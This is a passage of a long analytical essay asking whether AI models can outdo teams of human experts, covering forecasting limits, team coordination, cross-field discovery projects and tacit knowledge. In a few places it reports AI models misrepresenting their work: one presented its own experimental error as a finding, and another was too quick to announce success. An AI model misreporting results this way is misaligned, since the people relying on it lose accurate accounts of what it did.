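According to Willison, OpenAI said the August results came from an internal version of Astra, its "next major model". Astra is a general-purpose model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports only that the October results came from an unreleased internal model. Anthropic's results came from versions of Claude, which is also general-purpose. None of these models seems to have been built only for mathematics, but the companies haven't published how much mathematical training they had. The results are therefore consistent with a general learner trained intensively in one field, but they don't show that a model could get such results without that training.

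These results also don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because nobody has compared these systems with their base models on the same problems. But they show that a model isn't limited to imitating experts. There was no proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to copy, and averaging the work of people who had failed to find one would hardly have produced it.

In mathematics, then, AI has beaten the best experts, at least at solving problems that people have already stated precisely, though about 90% of the problems OpenAI posed produced no published result. Whether AI can do the same in other fields depends largely on whether they have a way to check answers that is as good as a proof checker, and on whether there are answers to find.

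### Limits that training can't remove

In some fields, experts perform poorly because nobody could do the work well. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human expertise to examine how capable an AI could become. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and mathematicians did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may face a new kind of case each time and never find out.

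Experts can be bad for two different reasons, and training helps with only one of them, a lack of feedback. A parole officer gets little feedback, but a model could train on the outcomes of every parole decision in the country. An AI may fairly easily beat the experts in fields like this, where people learn slowly from scattered evidence that someone could collect.

The other problem is that the future may not depend on anything observable now. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose joint work Sotala discusses, concluded that reliable intuition needs stable connections between cues and outcomes, and practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought medicine and firefighting had fairly stable connections, but individual share prices and long-term political events had practically none. Poker has stable connections, because good moves reliably improve a player's odds, but it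 also involves a lot of chance. A superhuman player therefore wins more money over a year but still loses many hands.

In a chaotic system, the accuracy of the initial measurements limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements gives two more days of useful forecast. Another 30 days would require measurements 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as accurate, and more computing power can't replace them.

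Sotala answers that even if there is a limit, people may be far from it. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. But in a later forecasting contest, some amateurs, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The contest used Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.5. Giving an 80% chance to something that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 by the end of the second. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

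So even in a field with famously bad experts, there was room to improve forecasts a few months ahead. An AI might improve on the superforecasters too. It would probably gain much less on questions about the next 30 years, because small accidents have time to grow into large differences.

Scarce evidence is a separate limit, because it applies even to perfectly regular things. Suppose the medical company wants to know which early signs show that a virus is about to mutate, and there have been only 20 comparable outbreaks. A rule that is right 80% of the time would be correct in about 16 of them, and one that is right 70% of the time in about 14. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about two, so the company can't tell which rule is better. It would need nearly 200 outbreaks to be reasonably sure. It could simulate thousands of outbreaks for its model to practise on, but the simulator's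 assumptions about early signs would have to come from the same 20 cases.

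## What could it do that a team of human experts could not?

If the medical company's model is only as good as a decent professional in each field, it can outdo a team only by combining those fields better than the team's members do. The possible gain depends on how badly teams combine them.

### Why experts work in teams

As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer or by specializing, but specialists need to work with others.

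Jones found all of these responses in late-twentieth-century US patent records in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each decade, the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, their chance of switching to another technical field between patents fell by about 6%, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%. At that rate, teams double in size about every 44 years.

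Teams have grown in science too. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. By the end of the period, a paper by a team was 6.3 times as likely as a paper by one author to get at least 1,000 citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but a difference this large suggests that teams handle the burden fairly well.

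A person who starts at 20 and needs ten years to master a field will have mastered three by 50, with time for few more before their career ends. A model that needs a month per field could master twelve in a year. A team of people can also cover many fields, but only by dividing the knowledge among its members.

### What gets lost between experts

People in a team share knowledge mostly by talking. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten experts form 45 pairs. If every pair spends an hour a week keeping each other informed, each expert spends nine hours a week on it. In a team of 41, each would spend 40 hours, a full working week.

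Real organisations avoid this with managers, meetings and summaries, which save time by leaving things out. The company's virologist will tell the lawyer whatever seems useful for a lawyer to know. If the virologist doesn't know that the contract freezes the sensor design, he or she has no reason to mention how fast the virus mutates.

Psychologists have measured a simple version of this loss by asking small groups to choose, for example, the best of three job candidates. In some groups, every member gets all the facts. In others, each member gets a few facts that everyone has plus some that nobody else has, and the best candidate stands out only once the group has pooled them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. The groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer, and they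 talked much more about the facts everyone already had than about the rest. Colleagues who have worked together for years presumably do better than strangers in a laboratory, though they also have far more information to share.

A model with both the contract and the virus data in its input is like a group whose members all have every fact. A model that has only learned both fields in training has a weaker advantage, because it still has to recall the right fact at the right moment. For example, Abreu and colleagues' model often could not link two experts' facts unless it wrote out the step in between.

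Teams also don't know whom to ask. Suppose the company's sensor gives false alarms in humid weather, and coffee roasters solved the same problem years ago. The company could hire a coffee roaster, but it has no reason to think of doing so. Better meetings wouldn't help, because nobody on the team knows the answer. A model that knows about both sensors and coffee roasting at least has a chance of noticing the connection.

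### Knowledge that is public but undiscovered

The best-known case of such a missed connection involves Raynaud's disease, in which cold narrows the small blood vessels in the fingers, so the fingers turn white and hurt. One set of papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stuck together too easily. Another set reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. Neither group of researchers paid attention to the other's papers.

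Don Swanson, an information scientist, read both. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he proposed that fish oil might help patients with the disease. A small blinded trial by DiGiacomo and colleagues in 1989 gave the idea some support. Among patients whose symptoms weren't caused by another disease, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease didn't clearly benefit.

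Swanson's case is good evidence that published work can contain valuable links that nobody has noticed. It's also evidence that people can find such links if they look, since one person with a library found this one. Most researchers don't look, because searching other fields at random would be a poor use of their time.

The number of places to look is very large. If human knowledge divides into 300 fields, they form 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 groups of three, or about 4.46 million. Suppose two specialists spend a day comparing notes for each pair. They would use 89,700 working days, which is about 390 years of work for one person. An AI could get through the same list cheaply, at the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed for a different purpose:

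| What the search compares | Number of comparisons | Tokens for each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of fields | 44,850 | 50,000 | $34,000 |
| Groups of three fields | 4.46 million | 50,000 | $3.3 million |
| Pairs of ideas, with 1,000 ideas per field | 45 billion | 1,000 | $675 million |

The last row is closer to the real problem, because Swanson connected particular findings about blood rather than the broad topics of nutrition and circulation. Nobody would pay $675 million for a search that includes pairs as unrelated as tooth enamel and salvage rights, so a searcher needs some judgment about which pairs to try.

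Sorting the results is harder still. Suppose an AI examines a million possible links, of which 100 are valuable, and a second AI checks them. If the checker approves 90% of the valuable links and 1% of the rest, it passes on 90 valuable links and 9,999 others. A human reviewer who picks one of these at random has less than a 1% chance of getting a valuable one. Being able to search so many links with little effort is therefore useful only if the checking is very accurate or people can easily test the links that were approved.

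Good combinations also tend to be less exotic than one might expect from the numbers. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analyzed the pairs of journals that 17.9 million papers cited together. The papers with the greatest impact drew mostly on conventional combinations but included a few unusual ones. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to conventional ones. So human teams already do some of this combining, and to do it better, an AI would also need a sound grasp of the conventional material.

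### Why models had made so few connections

In August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had more or less memorised all of human knowledge. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely notice that a treatment for one condition ought to work for another. This was a fair challenge to the combination route, since those models had read far more than Swanson had.

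Amodei answered that models knew plenty of facts but weren't yet quite skilled enough to put them together, and he expected that to change soon. When Patel raised the question again in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that people don't connect the facts they know either. Someone can use two words for decades without noticing that they share a root, then find it obvious once somebody points it out. Someone who knows two facts doesn't automatically see what follows from them, and there are too many pairs for anyone to check them all.

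Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, offered another explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People sometimes notice a connection between ideas while their minds wander, but a language model does nothing until someone gives it a prompt. Branwen proposed running a model in the background to pick two ideas at random and look for a connection. A second model would judge anything it found, and the system would save the good connections to combine with others later. Most of the computation would produce nothing useful, which Branwen considered unavoidable.

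If Amodei was right, stronger models should start to make connections during ordinary work, but if Branwen was right, someone has to direct them to look for connections.

In early 2026, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) said that AI had not yet fulfilled the hope of carrying knowledge across the natural sciences. She blamed the division of science into isolated fields, each with its own concepts and methods, and thought a generalist model that could move between them was needed. Two projects later that year are a better test of combining knowledge across fields. Both used stronger models and gave them something to look for, so we can't tell which mattered more.

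### Carrying methods between fields

The first project began after Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, was dissatisfied with Claude as a research assistant. *Vibe physics* describes how he wrote a theoretical physics paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year. It took more than 110 drafts, and Claude was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to check its work. He then looked instead for problems that suited Claude's existing strengths, such as programming and knowing a great deal about every field.

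Particle physicists predict the results of collisions with calculations called Feynman integrals. A single problem can involve thousands or even millions of them, and physicists have developed elaborate ways of reducing these to a small set. Biologists face a seemingly unrelated problem when they compare possible evolutionary trees. They want to know how well each tree explains the data, averaged over everything they don't know. This average, called the Bayesian evidence, is also an integral, and they usually estimate it by random sampling.

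According to *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), the two kinds of integral are the same mathematical object, so for many statistical models the physicists' methods can replace the biologists' estimate with an exact fraction. Neither group had to discover anything new, but hardly anyone knew both subjects well enough to see the connection.

Another transfer came from numerical analysis, the study of how computers calculate. Computers round numbers, and the small errors can grow. In one standard example, the hundredth number in a sequence should be about 6.00000002, but a computer working with 16 digits returns exactly 100 and gives no warning. Numerical analysts avoid this by having the program carry a proven margin of error through every step, so it reports when an answer is worthless. Schwartz applies exact methods of this kind to US ozone monitoring, where a site's compliance with the legal limit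 can depend on the final digit.

BootLoops is a collection of programs that Claude runs, repairs and adds to. The programs calculate every number, so the results don't depend on Claude's arithmetic. Claude's weights never change, and improvements go into the programs and their documentation. The project is therefore a good test of the combination route but not of training on demand. Claude suggested an ecological problem using the broad knowledge it already had, without further training in ecology. If existing knowledge is usually enough, the medical company might find useful links between fields without paying for training in each one.

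Schwartz and 19 colleagues worked on 36 papers in 18 fields over three months, according to *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, an article on the Dutch news site WATTBA. In physics, Claude completed 30 calculations, half of which nobody had done before. The team also found that the mix of tree species on a Panamanian island was changing 4.5 times as fast as a well-known ecological theory predicts. They applied the method that demographers use for human death rates to every sunspot recorded since 1874, and found that the longer a sunspot has lasted, the more likely it is to disappear.

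Experts contributed a lot to this. *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz's own account, describes many of the early connections as "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable". Specialists in each field then steered the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. They and Schwartz chose the most interesting of about 400 candidate problems. WATTBA reports that Claude was also too quick to announce success, and Schwartz found this harder to spot outside his own field.

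So this was a human team using AI, and the AI's distinctive contribution was to suggest where to look. A group that included a particle physicist and an evolutionary biologist could have found the link between their integrals, but no one had a reason to bring the two together. Georgia Channing of the AI company Hugging Face similarly told the magazine *Science* that physicists rarely spend months reading linguistics in search of methods.

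Schwartz describes the project as filling in the "convex hull" of science. If the known results of every field were pins in a board, the convex hull would be everything inside a rubber band stretched around them. A huge amount of that space is unexplored, and a system that explored it could be extremely valuable. But Schwartz says this approach doesn't try to push the boundary outwards in any one direction. A discovery that needs an entirely new idea would still require the depth route.

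Schwartz has a stake in the result, since he built the toolkit and Anthropic paid for the project. That doesn't affect whether a calculation is correct, but the ecologists and linguists should judge how much they gain from the work. The best sign that it is useful would be other researchers using the methods without Schwartz's involvement.

### A new enzyme system

The second project had much less human help. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found a previously unknown set of genes with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The genes belong to bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. One codes for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to that gene are a second gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, which resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became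 the basis of modern gene editing.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists asked AI agents for new reverse transcriptase systems and gave them a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents found about 200,000 groups of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people. The search took 21.5 hours without human input.

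The discovery came from a side investigation. One agent was reading the raw DNA sequence next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

The search used 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions, or about 227,000 tokens per session. At $15 per million tokens, the whole search would cost about $3,200. People also solved part of the sorting problem with little effort, because they had only 19 reports to read.

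This is impressive as unsupervised research, but it is weaker evidence for the combination route, because the agents used knowledge of genetics, programming and the scientific literature that many biology laboratories also have. Human teams have done well at similar searches. Researchers have identified more than 100 distinct bacterial defence systems, according to *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, a review of one such family. These include a group based on reverse transcriptases that scientists recognised in 2020. A human team could probably have found the new system with enough time and a reason to look there.

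The discovery's usefulness to biology, if it has any, is also still unclear (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. CRISPR also began as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, but presumably many other odd patterns led to nothing important.

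### More researchers than there are people

The strongest recent statement of the claim is probably *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith. According to its subtitle, AI can do things that human researchers can't, "even in groups".

The first of Smith's two main reasons is that the number of capable researchers no longer depends on the number of capable people. Universities can train more scientists, but the most talented people tend to become scientists anyway, so training more lowers their average ability. Smith cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that this effect has reduced the average ability of US researchers by 37–53%. Copying an AI avoids this problem because every copy is equally capable.

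Smith's other reason is the burden of knowledge. People take decades to reach the frontier of a field, and by then they may be past their most original years. An AI can absorb the literature very quickly and tell human scientists where the frontier is.

Both reasons support the view that AI will greatly speed up science. But if each AI researcher works on a separate question within one field, they differ from people only in speed and number. Smith explicitly leaves open whether huge numbers of agents can work together to solve individual problems much faster. They might have to work together this way to outdo human groups by combining knowledge.

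### Agents have to coordinate too

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but they still have to coordinate. Each copy can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so developers have to split large jobs. The copies then learn different things as they work. If one has read the contract and another has read the virus data, somebody has to tell the first what the second found. The 949 sessions in the enzyme search form 449,826 pairs, but the agents avoided most communication between pairs by working from written tasks and reports, much as people do.

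How much a team loses to coordination depends on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team in 180 set-ups. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39–70%. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times.

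Teams of AI agents can be worth using for research. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal tests of research questions. However, such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so part of the benefit would come from more computing.

Agents can also be bad at deferring to whichever of them knows best. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of language models organise themselves. The teams did up to 37.6% worse than their own best member. Telling them who the expert was didn't solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more. A group of fifty specialist models that behaved like this would waste much of its expertise, which is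 a reason to prefer one model with all the skills if consolidation works well enough.

Searching for links between fields suits a large team, since agents can examine thousands of pairs separately. Developing one link into a result is more like the planning task, so the company might do best to use many agents for the search and a single agent, given all the relevant material, to develop each promising link.

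As long as people direct the work, they also limit what the system can achieve. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a study Anthropic made of its own staff, whose AI agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. Human attention was the scarce resource. A system that produces a thousand cross-disciplinary ideas a day won't outdo anyone if the few people who can judge those ideas don't have time to do so.

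### A human team with the same AI

In the fair contest described earlier, the human team has no access to advanced AI. A team with access could use it to fix its own weaknesses, which are what give the AI system an advantage over it.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, offers some evidence that this works. It reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. Some had help from a language model. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39.

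On average, then, a person with AI did at least as well as two people from different fields, and adding a second person to the one with AI made little further difference. Without AI, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a mixture. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, and exceptional ideas matter more than average ones in research. The tasks were also short enough for a one-day workshop and covered two fields that already work together.

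AI doesn't automatically lead scientists to study a wider range of topics, though. *The Real Reason Science is Broken*, an op-ed by a neuroscience professor at New York University, discusses a study of 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with each other's work fell by 22%. Most of the period studied came before language models, when AI was mainly useful in fields with a lot of data. Even so, an AI that could connect distant fields won't do so if its users ask for faster results in their own.

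A team of people and AI is not always better than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI, but tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people sometimes overruled it when it was right.

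In Schwartz's project, people were still better at judging which questions were worth answering. They could pick the promising problems out of 400 partly because they knew what their colleagues argued about and what others had tried without success, much of which had probably never been published.

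## What do human experts know that it does not?

A model may be missing much more than the unpublished knowledge that guided Schwartz's colleagues. A language model learns from text and from tasks that someone has found a way to score. The medical company's model might therefore pass every virology test its trainers can write and still lack much of what a working virologist knows. If the work depends on that missing knowledge, the model hasn't reached expert level, and the argument's first premise is false.

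### Four kinds of missing knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. Much professional judgement is like this. An experienced engineer may feel that a sensor design is wrong before finding the fault. This tacit skill comes mostly from practice. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is by a laboratory safety specialist who acquired it gradually over nearly three decades.

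In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it goes unstated. People could put some of it into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it. Some of it is in the body, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community, and people absorb it by living there. A cyclist in city traffic, for example, also has to know what local drivers expect. Engineers can build a robot that balances, but Collins thought this social knowledge was the hardest kind for machines to acquire. Language models have since learned a surprising amount of it from text, including what counts as rude in an email.

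Bodily skill is a separate problem for a model without a body. A written laboratory procedure may include an instruction to move a liquid "gently", but Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that how gently depends on the liquid, the amount and the instrument. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A reader with laboratory experience replied that this was a slight exaggeration and that ordinary coordination is enough for most materials.

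Local facts are easy to state, but they are true only in one place and textbooks don't cover them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy runs largely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships are about to sail half empty. The manager of one of the company's factories may know that a certain supplier's "two weeks" means four. A biologist may know, to take Olvera's example, that the laboratory's incubator runs hot in warm weather.

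Human experts also know about unpublished results, especially failures. Suppose 40 laboratories test a sensor coating that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result. On average, two will conclude that it works. If only those two publish, a model trained on everything in print will have data on two successes and no failures. A researcher who has heard at conferences about even a few of the other 38 tests would not pursue the coating.

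### The case of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons design shows how much expertise can be missing from documents. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the weapons' spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge was crucial to the work. They defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

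The physicists who began the American atomic bomb programme in the Second World War expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi retell a story from the physicist Edward Teller. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

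If documents and theory were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which took a little over two years to build and test a bomb, but Britain still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Britain also had to build reactors to make its plutonium, and had less money. On the other hand, an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design, though they didn't have to build it.

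MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if designers stopped working and trained no successors, and that any later programme would partly have to reinvent them. Something like this happened to one material used in American warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had struggled to make the material again, because it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

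A model trained on every surviving document would be in a similar position to those later programmes, because it would have the papers without the people who did the work. Britain still built its bomb, and the United States eventually made its material again, but both needed years of trial and error to make up for the missing know-how. That delay is a serious handicap in a contest with a deadline and a smaller one otherwise.

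### Knowledge that it misremembers or doesn't use

Some of a model's mistakes look like missing knowledge even though the relevant fact was in its training text. The model may state the fact wrongly, or be able to state it correctly but fail to use it.

A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2025 shows why a model's accuracy isn't enough to judge its factual recall. Two of its small models answered short factual questions without looking anything up:

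| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false ones. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right. Both models are now old, and larger ones store more facts, so the figures are useful mainly for showing that gaps in a model's knowledge and its tendency to make things up are separate problems.

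Grading causes part of the second problem. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The company could grade its model this way while training it in contract law, and let it look up statutes, but neither remedy would help with a fact that nobody had written down.

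Unused knowledge is harder to notice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, an AI agent got the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next experiment. Graders compared its choice with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

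The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but lacked the judgement to see that it mattered. That judgement is much closer to Polanyi's tacit skill than to textbook knowledge. Another competent biologist might not have chosen the laboratory's next experiment either, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that the agents were 40% as good as a biologist.

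### How models do at real jobs

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. The six include the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such failures in an earlier round, where the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement or for learning a pattern from examples. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding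 about those models, where most researchers would first suspect their own set-up. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, but it didn't pick up what they had in common and crammed in far too much information. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

Two details weaken the result as evidence against the argument. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the test leaves out at least one thing that models can do. Epoch also tested general models as released, whereas the medical company would spend a month training its model for the job. We can't tell from Epoch's test how much of the gap that training would close.

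Programming inside a company depends more obviously on local facts, since every firm has its own rules for billing, tax and writing code. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases licensed from real companies. The best performer, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But some of the failures may have come from the difficulty of the programming, and an agent can often work out a company's conventions by reading its code.

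Freelance projects depend less on such facts, because clients have to explain to an outsider what they want. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's work on such projects at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors.

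### Questions about the laboratory and work in it

Models do very well on written questions about laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on practical questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, scored 43.8%. One might have expected the virologists' unwritten experience to give them the advantage, because the questions concerned problems that come up at the bench.

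But an AI that does well on questions about a subject may not be competent in the laboratory. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found this when AI agents designed experiments with an atomic-force microscope, operated it and analysed the results.

The largest test of whether language models can teach people laboratory skills took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language models or the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks modeled on how scientists produce a virus, working in a real laboratory without a teacher. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five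 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which suggests that watching someone's hands teaches things that text does not.

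*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' transcripts and notebooks to trace part of the low success rate to wrong choices of DNA and method, rather than poor manual skill. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had tried a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 12/29 (41%), rather than 12/56 (21%).

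The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. This part of the failure came from false answers rather than a lack of unwritten knowledge. The trial's results also depended partly on the novices. A novice can't always ask the right question or tell good advice from bad, so a model might have the relevant knowledge and still fail to convey it.

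The researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet to help them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. If these estimates are right, manual skill is easier to train than judgement, and experienced biologists are hard to replace because of their judgement.

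### Experts have gaps too

The virologists who averaged 22.1% were answering questions in their own specialities. Someone with a doctorate in physics may know much of physics outside their speciality only at an undergraduate level, and may have forgotten some of that. *SciPredict* (2026), which compares how well models and people predict experimental results, matches its human experts to questions by subfield as well as field. So a model that lacks part of what experts know may still know more of the field than any one of them.

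This reply works well for local facts. In a fair contest, the people start when the problem arrives, so a newly hired engineer doesn't know either that the supplier who promises delivery in two weeks takes four. The reply works partly for unpublished results, because each researcher has heard of only a few failures, although a team of ten has heard of more. It is weak for tacit or physical skill, because experts take those with them to a new job.

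### Writing it down

The model lacks some knowledge only because nobody has recorded it. The company can give it the notebooks from its own failed experiments and ask the factory manager about suppliers. This covers most local facts and the company's own unpublished results, but not the failures of competitors, who have no reason to share them. Ordinary tests can also give a false picture of daily work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of raw results, and introduces 100 tasks on raw data instead.

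Written records can also capture some tacit skill. *SciΠvot* (2026) collected 248 cases in which a senior researcher had corrected a research project's plan. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects read the records and chose between two plans, with an AI assistant to explain the material. They picked the senior researcher's choice in 182 cases, or 73.4%. Guessing would have got half right, so their score matches knowing the answer in 47% of cases and guessing in the rest. Someone with scientific training could therefore recover about half of the senior researchers' judgement from documents.

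Experts may not even be the best people to write down what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment on teachers' tacit knowledge in which participants received accounts written by language models, the experts' own accounts, or none. As the title indicates, the models' accounts did better than the experts'. But teaching happens largely in words, which gives a model plenty to work from, whereas a transcript of an operation would leave out most of what the surgeon does.

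Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some tacit knowledge in the life sciences. Beginners' enthusiasm for YouTube is a small example. A video can teach a person part of a bodily skill, but a model given the same video has no hands to carry out the skill.

### Finding it out by experiment

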